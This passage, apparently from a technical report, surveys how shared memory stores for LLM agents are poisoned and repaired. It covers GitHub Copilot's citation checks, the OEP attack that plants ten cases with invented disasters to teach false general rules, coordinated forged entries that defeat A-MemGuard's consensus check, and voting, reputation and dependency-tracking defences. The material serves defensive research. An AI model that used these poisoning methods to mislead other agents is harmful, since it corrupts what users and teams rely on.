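An approved entry can go out of date. For example, if the team moved the online shop's staging database, the address in the entry would be wrong. A session about to use the address can check it against the current configuration file, which didn't exist when the reviewer approved the entry. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), defences are most developed at the stage when an agent retrieves an entry.

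### How GitHub Copilot's memory works

In January 2026 GitHub released a memory shared by several agents of its coding assistant, Copilot, including one that writes code and one that reviews it. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* explains that GitHub first considered a background service to merge duplicates, settle conflicts and remove stale entries. That service would have been complex and expensive, and agents would still have had to compare entries with the code in front of them. Developers work on separate branches of a project and abandon some of them, so a fact can be true on one branch and false on another.

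GitHub's solution is to store each fact with citations to the code that supports it. In its example, a reviewing agent sees one pull request change the same version number in three files, and saves this entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Keeping the API version synchronised |
| Fact | The version must be the same in the client code, the server code and the documentation |
| Citations | One line in each of the three files |
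| Reason | A mismatch can break the integration or cause subtle bugs |

The entry then goes through five stages:

1. **Storage.** The agent calls a storage tool when it finds something likely to matter in later tasks. Only work started by someone with write access to the repository can produce a repository entry.
2. **Retrieval.** When a session starts, the system adds the repository's most recent entries to the prompt.
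3. **Citation check.** Before using an entry, the agent opens the cited lines on the current branch and compares them with the fact.
4. **Correction or refresh.** If the code contradicts the entry or a cited location doesn't exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the citations hold and the entry is useful, the agent stores it again with a new date.
5. **Expiry.** The system deletes the entry after 28 days, a limit that GitHub (2026) set in *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview* to remove stale information.

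An agent that later changes the version in the server code sees the entry and updates the other two files. The check takes a few file reads, and GitHub found that it added no significant delay. But the protection depends on the agent following an instruction in its prompt to check. An agent may also notice a problem and act on the entry anyway.

Expiry limits how long an undetected false entry can do harm, but it also removes true entries that agents rarely need. The shop's warning about refund tests would disappear if nobody worked on refunds for four weeks.

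### Changes during 2026

GitHub turned Copilot Memory on by default for individual subscribers in March (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). By May it also stored personal preferences, which apply to one user across repositories. *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a permission prompt showing whether a new entry will be private or visible to every contributor. Repository administrators can also switch the memory off, but existing entries remain. In June GitHub extended preferences to company plans and let administrators export and delete them (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*, 2026).

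Agents now refresh entries by voting. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, an agent can upvote an entry it has verified instead of saving a duplicate, or downvote an outdated entry and store a replacement. If a user asks the agent to forget something, the agent only downvotes it, and permanent deletion has to be done from the settings page. The 28-day limit now applies to unused entries, and according to GitHub's documentation, the timer may reset when Copilot validates and uses an entry.

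Keeping the results of earlier checks seems to help agents. *MemGuard* (2026) presents a system that stores a verifier's verdict and confidence with each record of past work, then uses them to rank, merge or retire records. The system beat the strongest earlier memory method tested in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. Using the verifier only once, as a filter, gave a smaller gain.

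### What GitHub's tests covered

GitHub planted false entries in test repositories. In every test case, agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the entries. GitHub didn't publish the number of cases.

It also tested the memory on real developers' work. The developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Of the feedback on the reviewing agent's comments, 77% was positive with memory and 75% without. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference. But both tests compared memory with no memory, so they don't show how much the citation check contributed. Measuring that would require a third group of agents with memory but no check.

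The planted facts contradicted the code, and their citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent locations. An agent can catch such an entry by opening the cited file. The test didn't cover claims that can't be checked against the code, claims whose citations are real but only seem to support them, or lessons that are true but don't apply to the task.

### Preferences and policies

According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot checks facts against the current branch, but uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies. A preference may come with a quotation from the user, which shows what the user said but not how widely they meant it to apply.

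Company policies can be even harder to check. If the shop's store contains the entry "Refunds over £200 need a manager's approval" and no file mentions the limit, an agent can't verify the entry by reading it more carefully. Leong found that telling agents to verify recalled facts gave little protection, and also tried screening documents as the agent retrieved them. Small classifiers and judge models passed the fake compliance memo, while three frontier models flagged it. But that memo contained a suspicious order to forward all email to an outsider, and the frontier models might miss a false refund limit because it doesn't look suspicious.

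Sharma offers a proof that no filter that judges entries by content alone can guarantee protection, because an attacker with unlimited attempts can always write a fluent, relevant, false entry that passes. The theorem is too strong if taken literally, since a filter that rejects everything lets no attack through. In practice, though, a useful check still needs information from outside the entry, such as the code, a company register or a record of origin.

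### Citations that only seem to support a claim

GitHub's example shows that a real citation may not fully support its entry. The three cited lines show that the version numbers matched when the agent saved the entry, but not that they *must* match. If a developer later updates only the server code, the code will contradict the entry, and the agent will have to decide whether the entry is out of date or the developer forgot the other two files. GitHub wants the reviewing agent to flag the omission, but its general instruction for contradictions is to correct the entry. An agent that followed this instruction too readily would delete the rule it needed to catch the omission.

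An entry can also be wrong even when its citation supports most of it. The shop's shortened entry, "Run the integration tests against the staging database", could cite a configuration file that names the staging database as the test target. The exception for refund tests is in another file. An agent that opens only the cited line would confirm the entry, renew it and wipe the staging data. To catch the error, it would also have to look for exceptions.

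The cited file may itself be wrong. If an agent copies a false entry into the project's documentation and a later entry cites that documentation for the same claim, the check passes even though the claim's only source is the original false entry.

### True lessons that don't apply elsewhere

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on agents that turn past cases into general rules. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits ten cases. Each describes an unusual situation, a lesson that fits it, and an invented disaster that would result from ignoring the lesson. In one set of cases, an agent books trips without checking the weather, and the travellers run into a hurricane and a blizzard. The agent under attack concludes that it must check the forecast before *any* travel booking, and later does so for a flight to an indoor business meeting.

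In the medical version, the agent learned to prefer the diagnosis with the most severe possible consequences. It then chose dengue fever for a patient whose joint pain pointed to chikungunya, a milder disease.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents got right. GPT-4o ran in a simple agent and GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw.

| Model and task | No memory | Normal memory | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
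| GPT-4o, maths | 83 | 91 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 84 | 87 | 43 |
| GPT-4o, tool use | 94 | 98 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 96 | 99 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4, medicine | 92 | 93 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4, tool use | 98 | 100 | 96 |

In the tool-use tasks, the main effect was wasted work. GPT-5.4 averaged 3.1 steps per task after the attack, up from 1.3. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini applied the bad rule in about 30% of tasks, compared with 44% to 73% for those running on four stronger models.

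The attack's success came mostly from the invented disasters. In maths, it succeeded 59% of the time with them and 15% without. It also worked best when every case the agent was summarising came from the attacker, and had little effect when most cases were ordinary. Drawing a store's rules from many users' work together, rather than from a single conversation, should therefore make it harder to attack this way.

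Checking the cases for falsehoods helps only a little, because each lesson is sound in its own setting. A model that audited content for errors and harm cut the success rates of four other attacks to below 15%, but cut this attack's rate only from 59% to 40%. Wang and colleagues also tested two defences that check whether a lesson generalises before the agent is allowed to store it. The table gives attack success in percent.

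| Defence | Maths | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 52 | 72 |
| Search for a wider range of cases | 37 | 27 | 46 |
| Debate between several agents | 29 | 21 | 31 |

Unlike these defences, an agent that reads the lesson later knows the new task and can compare it with the original cases. GitHub already prompts agents to check an entry's relevance as well as its accuracy. But the lesson "always check the weather before booking" has lost the conditions that made it sensible, so the entry has to include them or link to them. Zep Agent Skills, a system covered in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, links the parts of each stored procedure to the runs that support them.

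Access to the cases doesn't fully protect agents from the attack. When agents worked directly from the cases instead of a general rule, the attack still succeeded in 47% of maths tasks, 34% of medical tasks and 65% of tool-use tasks.

### Comparing several entries

When there is no outside source to check, a system can compare an entry with others that it retrieved for the same request. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, built a defence on this idea. For a request $q$, it retrieves $K$ entries, normally four, and has a model reason from the request and one entry at a time. This gives $K$ separate lines of reasoning, $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K$. The system measures how far each one diverges from the rest and keeps entry $m_i$ only if

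$$S(\rho_i, \{\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K\}) \le \tau$$

where $S$ is the divergence and $\tau$ is a threshold. For example, "Give priority to urgent-looking emails" seems harmless by itself. When a phishing email arrives, reasoning from that entry favours the attacker's message, while reasoning from the other three doesn't. The system saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", and the agent revises any later plan that resembles it.

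On a hospital records agent, A-MemGuard cut the attack success rate at the retrieval stage from 100% to about 2% or less. The end-to-end success rate fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the search method. On a question-answering task, it fell only from 48% to 43% in the weakest case. Against attacks like MINJA, A-MemGuard cut the success rate from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama 3.1 8B, both of which are now old models.

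Accuracy on harmless hospital tasks changed by between −12 and +1 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Wei and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as "minimal", which understates it for some configurations.

This defence worked better when the agent retrieved more entries. Attacks on the hospital agent succeeded 42% of the time with two entries and 4% with eight. Without such a check, retrieving more entries had helped the attacker. With the check, the extra entries make the planted one stand out because most of them are legitimate, but each requires another round of reasoning.

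The method assumes that most retrieved entries are sound. An attacker can break this assumption by planting many entries that agree with one another. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops attacks that plant few entries but fails when forged entries become the consensus. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das try to catch such coordinated attacks by using the entries' metadata, which other defences ignore.

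Honest errors can form a consensus too. The shop's eight records of clearing the cache all agree, so a new entry with the correct cause, the timing fault, would be the outlier. Comparison also can't help when the system retrieves only one entry. In that case, an adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check and passes the entry to the agent.

### Limiting the influence of any one entry

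Sharma's SMSR limits how often a planted entry can affect an answer, without trying to identify the entry. It first discards entries that lack a valid digital signature, which stops outsiders who write directly to the store. To limit attackers who can get entries signed, it then answers from several random draws of search results and takes the most common verdict.

Sharma derives an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. Let $r$ be the chance that a single draw contains a planted entry. With five draws, the attacker needs at least three that contain one, so the chance of success is at most

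$$\delta = \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} r^i\, (1-r)^{5-i}$$

Suppose there are 20 candidates, one of them planted, and each draw takes five. Then $r = 5/20 = 0.25$, and

$$\delta = 10(0.25)^3(0.75)^2 + 5(0.25)^4(0.75) + (0.25)^5 \approx 10.4\%$$

This is slightly above the 8.0% that Sharma measured, but the limit rises quickly with more planted entries:

| Planted entries among 20 | Chance that a draw contains one | Limit on attack success |
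|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% |

To keep the limit at 10% or below, a team needs 21 candidates for one planted entry, 39 for two and 57 for three. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the team estimates the number of entries an attacker can plant. Capping how much each user can write and filtering out near-duplicates help keep that number small.

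The calculation cautiously assumes that every draw with a planted entry produces the attacker's answer. It also assumes that the attacker needs three votes, but the system chooses among three verdicts (correct, malicious and neither), so two malicious votes could tie with two correct ones. If ties went to the attacker, the limit for one planted entry would be about 37% instead of 10.4%.

The verdicts also raise a practical problem, because a judge that could reliably label answers as malicious could discard them without a vote. A deployed system would more likely have to group answers by meaning. Counting identical wording is not enough, because planted claims tend to produce the same sentence each time, while honest answers vary in wording. In a small test, attacks succeeded 93% of the time when the system counted exact wording and 13% when it counted verdicts on the same answers.

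SMSR uses ten model calls per request instead of one, and in a small test it lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 90% to 85%. Sharma also compared it with a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which answers once with memory and once without, and ignores the memory if the two answers differ. Only 3.8% of attacks succeeded against this defence. But the questions were about a fictional company's policies, which the model couldn't know without memory, so this defence would probably reject true entries too.

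SMSR can also suppress true entries. If the shop's warning about refund tests is the only one of 20 candidates that mentions the danger, it has the same 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three of five draws. A team using SMSR would have to put such warnings in a file that every session loads.

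## Reverting bad entries and what was built on them

Some bad entries will pass every check, and the harm they do depends on how soon someone removes them. On Wikipedia, an editor can revert a page in a few clicks. This republishes an earlier version and keeps the bad one in the history, where anyone can inspect it.

### How quickly Wikipedia removes damage

A study in The Signpost (2009), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, found that vandalism on the English Wikipedia lasted a median of four minutes, although some subtle vandalism lasted for months or years.

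Much of this speed comes from programs. ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time, and *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treated the breakdowns as a natural experiment. Volunteers and other tools eventually reverted the bad edits, but the time to revert almost doubled while the bot was down. A team's memory store may have no such backup, since few people read it out of interest.

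False information that looks like a normal article can last much longer. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 Wikipedia hoax articles about invented people, things and events. Volunteers check new articles soon after they appear. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that check but only 96% within a month, and about 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. These figures are optimistic because they leave out hoaxes that nobody has found.

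People are not very good at spotting hoaxes by reading. When Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax next to a real article, they picked out the hoax 66% of the time and tended to trust whichever article was better formatted. A program got 86% right, and it also used information from outside the article, such as how often other articles had mentioned the subject before the article existed.

### Reads before removal

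Damage to a busy page can do more harm in four minutes than damage to a page that nobody visits does in a month. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) therefore counted how many times people viewed damaged pages. It found about 2.1 million incidents of damage between September 2002 and October 2006.

| Estimated views before repair | Share of incidents |
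|---|---|
| One at most | 42% |
| More than 100 | 11% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.75% |
| More than 10,000 | 0.06% |

The damaged pages had about 188 million views, an average of 90 per incident, though many incidents had practically no readers. In the worst case, someone deleted the whole text of the article "Message", and people viewed the empty page 120,000 times over 35 hours. Editors changed that article only about once every 19 days. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it, so a popular page doesn't necessarily get repaired quickly.

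These counts are rough because the researchers identified damage from later reverts whose comments suggested a repair. This method missed 38% of the versions that human judges considered damaged, and the judges found no damage in 23% of the versions it flagged. Only about 20% of the incidents that judges examined involved misinformation. Most of the others were easier to notice, such as nonsense or obscenity, so false entries in an agent's memory would probably last longer.

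For a shared store, the measure to watch is the number of sessions that read a bad entry before someone removes it:

$$\text{reads} = \text{sessions per hour} \times \text{hours until removal}$$

If 40 sessions read a bad entry each hour and someone removes it after six hours, it has reached 240 sessions. If those sessions acted on it as often as HERMES did on average in MPBench (65%), it would have changed the behavior of about 156 of them. An entry that two sessions read each day would take four months to reach 240. A team with limited time should therefore check the most-read entries first. It could also show a new entry to only a few sessions at first, which would give people time to notice a problem.

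A shared memory system can log every retrieval, so the team can find out exactly which sessions read a bad entry. This is an advantage over Wikipedia, whose editors can't contact the people who read a false article.

Partial repairs can leave damage. In October 2005 a vandal replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with false claims. The next day someone deleted the claims but didn't restore the introduction, which stayed missing until February. Restoring the last good version would have fixed both problems.

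Restoring an old version also discards good changes made since. If agents have changed a memory file five times and the second change was bad, going back to the version before it loses the three good changes that followed. Version control can often undo a single change and keep the later ones, unless they affect the same lines. A database store can do this too if it keeps old versions of each entry instead of overwriting them.

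### When automated editors revert each other

If agents can revert entries on their own, they might keep undoing each other's work. Tsvetkova and colleagues, in *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), studied this among Wikipedia's bots, using edits made to 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Computer bots are like humans, having fights lasting years*, each bot on English Wikipedia undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times over the ten years, compared with 24 times on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. Some of these exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even simple bots designed to be helpful can end up pointlessly undoing each other's edits.

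Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that most of these reverts weren't conflicts. For example, when someone renames an article, a bot updates the pages that redirect to it. If someone later changes the name back, another bot updates those pages again, which restores their earlier text. This counts as one bot reverting another, even though both ran the same code and did what their operators wanted.

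Geiger and Halfaker sorted reverts between bots by the summaries that bots leave with their edits, and checked samples by hand. On English Wikipedia's articles, 45% of these reverts fixed redirects and 49% maintained links between language editions. They identified only 1.39% as fights. In 93.2% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted back.

The share of reverts that were fights depends partly on the period. Geiger and Halfaker's data ran to 2016 and so included a cleanup in 2013, when one approved bot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots because a central database had made their links unnecessary. But even without the reverts that maintained such links, fights would make up less than 3% of the rest. Geiger and Halfaker's conclusion is better supported, because they looked at what the reverts did instead of only counting them.

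Some conflicts between bots were real. Mathbot wrote certain links in a long form and FrescoBot shortened them, so the two bots undid each other's work from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair, while its edit summaries described the deletions as "rescuing" sources. AnomieBOT kept restoring the deleted parts, and the two bots made 396 reverts on 15 pages.

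A burst of reverts can also reveal a faulty bot. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane examined four bots over three weeks in January 2019 and found no fights between bots. But one of the four, RonBot, had wrongly tagged many articles about American footballers as lacking a playing position. On its busiest day, bots or people reverted 87% of its edits.

In a shared store, a single revert between agents is weak evidence of a problem, since agents will often replace each other's entries just because an address or version number has changed. Repeated reverts of one entry, or a sudden rise in reverts of one agent's work, deserve a closer look.

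### Limits on repeated reverting

Wikipedia's three-revert rule bars editors from reverting the same page more than three times in 24 hours, with exceptions such as removing obvious vandalism. Bots face further controls. On English Wikipedia, a committee must approve each task before a bot may edit articles, the bot's operator must respond to complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions.

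The three-revert rule would not work well for agents. It counts reverts by each editor, so fifty agents could revert an entry 150 times in a day without any of them breaking the rule. It would also miss slow edit wars. FrescoBot ran only once every month or two, so its edit war with Mathbot never came close to the limit.

A shared store would need to count reversals of each entry, across all agents and over months. It would also have to compare entries by meaning, because an agent that restores a claim may word it differently. Researchers usually detect reverts on Wikipedia by looking for identical text, which would miss a reworded claim.

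After the second reversal, for example, the system could stop agents from changing the entry and send both versions, with the evidence for each, to a person. Until that person decides, sessions should load the last version someone endorsed, or a warning that the entry is in dispute. If the system froze the current version instead, an attacker could keep their own version in use by making the last change before the freeze.

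The controls on bots are easier to apply to agents. An agent that tidies the store should have a defined task, a person responsible for it, and a way for others to stop it. The system should also record the exact text that changed, since CyberBot II's edit summaries show that an agent's description of its work can be wrong.

### Why removing one entry is not enough

By the time someone removes a bad entry, other sessions may have saved conclusions based on it. If one read in twenty leads to a new entry, the 240 reads in the earlier example produce 12 derived entries, which stay in the store after the original is deleted. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study called SkillJack, in which 80% of attacks that worked through stored skills continued after the original poisoned records were deleted.

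Common memory systems don't solve this problem. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including Mem0, after a source entry had been deleted or corrected, or a tool had changed. Agents could still access between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries.

A team could restore the whole store from a backup made before the bad entry arrived. This removes the bad entry and everything derived from it, but also everything else agents have saved since the backup. If agents save 2,000 entries a day, going back a week to remove one bad entry deletes about 14,000 others.

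### Tracing and rechecking derived entries

Computer scientists developed the ideas behind more selective repair long before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a "truth maintenance system", a program that stores the reasons for each of its beliefs and rechecks a belief when those reasons no longer hold. In 2002 Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu published a method for repairing databases after a malicious transaction. It finds the later transactions that depended on the damaged data, directly or indirectly, and undoes their effects while keeping unrelated work.

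Applied to shared memory, the repair has five steps:

1. When an agent saves an entry, the system records its supports, meaning the entries and outside evidence it rests on. It also records whether each support is enough alone or the entry needs several together.
2. When someone finds a bad entry, the system withdraws it so that no new session can read it.
3. The system follows the recorded links to find every entry derived from it, and withdraws those too for the time being.
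4. It puts back the derived entries that have enough support without the bad one.
5. A person or a program rechecks the rest, then corrects or deletes them.

Suppose an agent at the online shop reads a forged help page and saves entry A, a false claim that the payment provider rejects orders of more than 20 items. Other agents then build on it.

| Entry | Content | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| A | The payment provider rejects orders of more than 20 items | Forged help page |
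| B | The 20-item limit causes our checkout failures | A alone, or C alone |
| C | Splitting large orders will prevent checkout failures | B |
| D | Some large orders fail at checkout | A alone, or the server's error log alone |
| E | Procedure: when a large order fails, split it and try again | C and D together |

Nobody has tested entry C. One agent inferred it from entry B, and another later cited it as confirmation of B. Once entry A is removed, B and C support only each other.

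The team discovers that the help page was forged and withdraws A. B and D were derived from A, C from B, and E from C and D, so the system withdraws all four. A simple check for remaining support would now put B back because it has C, and C back because it has B. To avoid this mistake, the system starts with evidence that doesn't depend on A and works outwards. Let $S_0$ be that evidence, which here is just the error log. In each round, the system adds every entry that the set so far fully supports:

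$$S_{n+1} = S_n \cup \{v : \text{some sufficient group of supports for } v \text{ lies within } S_n\}$$

In the first round, the process adds D, because the error log is enough to support it. In the second round, it adds nothing, because B needs A or C, C needs B, and E needs both C and D. The process then stops, with D restored and B, C and E still to be rechecked by someone. Doyle's system likewise did not accept beliefs supported only by each other.

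If a developer rechecks C by testing it and finds that splitting orders does prevent failures, the result is new evidence, and the system can restore C and E. B still has to be corrected, because the provider has no such limit. The test doesn't show why splitting helps, so the system should no longer count C as support for B.

### Repair systems for agent memory

Zhao and colleagues' system, MemoRepair, withdraws everything derived from a bad entry before repairing anything. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence, tests each new version, and publishes a version only if it and the entries it depends on pass. Skipping the withdrawal would cut the repair time by about half, but agents could read the bad entries while the repair runs.

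If the links are complete, no affected entry stays available, but many entries never return. On a benchmark of tool-using agents, MemoRepair republished between 22% and 45% of the derived entries it classified as repairable, depending on what had changed. Attempting every possible repair would have raised this only to between 25% and 49%. On a second benchmark, MemoRepair republished 5% after deletions, because many entries couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source.

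The choice of test also affects how many outdated entries get through. Checking that a rebuilt entry had the right format let through 88.6% of outdated entries, and running only task tests let through 29.8%.

Missing links do damage far out of proportion to their number. The table shows what happened when Zhao and colleagues removed some links at random.

| Links missing | Affected entries still available |
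|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

A single missing link can hide every entry further down the chain. If the system needs $n$ links in a row to find an entry and each is missing with probability $p$, it misses the entry with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $n = 19$, this formula gives 9%, 17%, 32% and 62%, close to the measured results. An agent that forgets to cite one source in a hundred could therefore leave a large part of the damage in place. The surrounding program should record what each session reads, instead of relying on the agent to list its sources.

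In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system that repairs the agent's answer as well as its memory store. The system traces which claims, plans and tool calls depended on a bad entry, keeps those with independent support, and has the agent redo only the affected steps that matter for the answer. They tested it with GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Each method received a list of the bad entries, so the test didn't measure how well the methods could find them.

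All figures in the table are percentages except the number of model calls. The last column is the share of all cases in which the answer was correct both after the repair and when the agent repeated the request with the repaired store.

| Method | Correct after repair | Good entries kept | Model calls | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole store | 41 | 0 | 4.0 | 33 |
| Delete every entry the agent had retrieved | 34 | 79 | 4.1 | 19 |
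| Let a model judge what to repair | 77 | 100 | 9.8 | 68 |
| Trace links, redo selected steps | 85 | 100 | 5.7 | 63 |
| Trace links, redo nearly every step | 84 | 100 | 24.0 | 78 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the first column, where their method of redoing selected steps does best. But 26.6% of its correct answers failed when the agent repeated the request, so its lasting success rate is

$$0.853 \times (1 - 0.266) \approx 63\%$$

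This is slightly worse than letting a model judge what to repair. Redoing nearly every step gave the most lasting repairs but took four times as many model calls. The last column matters more than the first for a shared store, because many later sessions will read the store.

The experiment is also a weak test of cleaning up derived entries. The system examined 143 of them, judged that 141 still had trusted support, and withdrew none. Its rule is lenient, since an entry may stay if any path leads back to a trusted source. Under such a rule, the shop's procedure E could stay because D leads back to the error log, even though E's other support, C, is gone.

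### What a repair cannot undo

Removing an entry from the store doesn't remove it from sessions that have already loaded it. A long-running session could still act on the entry, or include it in a summary and save it again. The system has to stop those sessions or send them the correction. The team also has to remove the original document if it can, because another agent may read it and write the same entry again, as happened with GPT-5.1 and the fake compliance memo. Keeping the withdrawn entry in an archive that sessions can't search would help the system detect it if it is saved again.

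Some agents also learn skills by adjusting a model's weights, and cleaning the store does not undo these changes. In Zhao and colleagues' test of such a skill, repairing the store alone raised a measure of forgetting only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Repairing the store and also training the model to forget the withdrawn material raised it to 86.4%.

Copies of a bad entry outside the store may be impossible to retract. Kumar and colleagues describe a Wikipedia hoax that invented an Aboriginal Australian god, "Jar'Edo Wens". Before anyone exposed it in 2015, at least one nonfiction book had listed him as a real god.

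The actions an agent took because of a bad entry are often the hardest part to repair. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles them separately from stored text. When someone retracts an entry, the system also retracts the beliefs derived from it and withdraws the affected summaries until an agent can rebuild them. It records each resulting action as either needing reversal or irreversible. If an agent paid a refund because of a false entry, the system flags the payment but can't get the money back. Because it classifies each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, it can't represent a refund that is reversible for a day and then becomes final.

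Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million possible states of MemTX and found none in which an entry stayed active after an entry it was derived from had been retracted. Earlier checks had exposed a bug that allowed this, and the researchers fixed it. The guarantee covers only recorded links between entries. It also doesn't extend to effects outside the memory, because MemTX records that an action needs reversing but does not reverse it.

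MemTX also blocks irreversible tool calls while relevant new entries are still drafts. A team could go further and make agents wait before taking an irreversible action that depends on a recent entry. In the earlier example, where someone removed the bad entry after six hours, a one-day wait would have prevented all the irreversible actions that depended on it, but it would also have delayed every legitimate refund based on a new entry by a day.

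## Reputation, voting and agreement among agents

A team that can't check every entry could spend less time reviewing agents whose past entries have proved reliable, or have several agents vote on entries that no person has time to read. Open platforms have long used both methods, but they depend on conditions that groups of agents often fail to meet.

### Reputation from edits that last

*A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) describes a reputation score that doesn't require users to rate each other. Contributors gain reputation when later editors keep their changes and lose it when later editors quickly undo them.

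The system compares three versions of a page: the one before the edit ($v_{i-1}$), the edited one ($v_i$), and a later one saved by someone else ($v_j$). The distance $d$ between two versions is roughly the number of words that differ. The quality of the edit is

$$\frac{d(v_{i-1}, v_j) - d(v_i, v_j)}{d(v_{i-1}, v_i)}$$

This measures how far the edit moved the page towards its later state. Suppose an author changes 10 words and the next editor adjusts the result slightly. The later version is 10 words away from the original and 2 words away from the edited version, so the quality is

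$$\frac{10 - 2}{10} = 0.8$$

If the next editor had restored the original, the distances would have been 0 and 10, and the quality would have been −1. An edit that the next editor leaves untouched scores +1. A replaced word counts as half a word of distance, so an added paragraph still scores +0.5 if someone rewrites all of it at the same length.

The judgement of a reputable editor carries more weight. With Adler and de Alfaro's settings, the judgement of an editor at the maximum reputation counts about 105 times as much as a newcomer's. A full revert lowers an author's reputation nearly nine times as much as an untouched edit raises it, not counting a separate reward for new text that survives.

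A test of the system compared each author's reputation, calculated from earlier edits only, with how long the author's next edit lasted. On French Wikipedia, later editors soon undid 5.7% of all edits by registered authors, measured by the amount of text changed. For authors in the lowest fifth of the reputation scale, the figure was 23.9%. Reputation therefore helped predict which edits would last, but most edits by low-reputation authors lasted, and those authors made only 32% of the short-lived edits.

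Some good edits are short-lived, for example because the news they cover has changed. Volunteers who judged a sample from Italian Wikipedia rated 66% of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors as bad, compared with 16% of those by other authors. A simple count of past edits predicted short-lived edits almost as well as the reputation score did. Adler and de Alfaro argue that authors would make pointless edits if they knew the count mattered. But nobody was trying to game their own score either, because they calculated it after the edits were made.

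### Where reputation fails for agents

A Wikipedia editor who changes one paragraph has often read the paragraphs around it, so leaving them alone is a mild form of approval. Agents mostly save separate entries and read only what a search returns. An entry can last for months because nobody read it, or because the agents that did couldn't tell whether it was true.

Suppose that 5% of new entries are false, that each reader removes a false entry with probability $c$, and that nobody removes a true one. After 20 readings, the share of surviving entries that are false is

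$$\frac{0.05\,(1-c)^{20}}{0.05\,(1-c)^{20} + 0.95}$$

If readers catch a false entry 30% of the time, only about 0.004% of the surviving entries are false. If they catch it 2% of the time, 3.4% are false, little better than at the start. The formula also holds only if readers make mistakes independently. If they are all copies of one model, an entry that misled the first will probably mislead the other 19. A store should therefore credit an entry only when a session has tested it or compared it with its source, as GitHub Copilot's agents are supposed to do before they upvote one.

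Reputation also has to be tied to a lasting identity. Wikipedia contributors can abandon a bad reputation by opening a new account, so Adler and de Alfaro had to give newcomers the same low score as proven offenders. Operators can replace an agent's identity just as easily, or register a hundred agents that preserve one another's entries. A reputation system can prevent some of this if it gives no extra reputation for splitting a contribution or coordinating several identities.

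An agent can be copied, so fifty sessions can run under one name, and a change of model or instructions can suddenly alter how all of them behave. Wikipedia hardly has this problem. A team could attach reputation to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools, and reset it when any of these changes. It should also record which person is responsible for each agent, since people are harder to replace.

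Even a deserved reputation does not protect against a malicious page the agent has just read, and an attacker would prefer to mislead a trusted agent because others rely on its entries. A team can use an agent's record to decide which of two entries with the same integrity label to review first, but a good record should not raise the label.

### Trust scores for individual entries

A system can also score each entry instead of its writer. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested this approach on the hospital agent, whose users all share one memory. A guard running on the same model as the agent gave each proposed entry a trust score from 0 to 1. The score depended on whether the entry was relevant, its code was safe, and its answer matched the known correct one. Suspicious phrases, such as an instruction to use one patient's records in place of another's, lowered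 the score.

Only entries with high scores went into the store. Their scores then fell with age, and the agent ignored any entry whose score dropped below a threshold. The researchers tested the defence against 101 attack queries, once with each of two models.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed entries | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Stored | 0 | 82 |
| Stored and poisoned | 0 | 54 |
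| Highest score of a rejected entry | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score of every stored entry | – | 1.00 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected every entry, including harmless ones, so no poisoned entries were stored but the agent had no memory to use. With Gemini, two thirds of the stored entries were poisoned.

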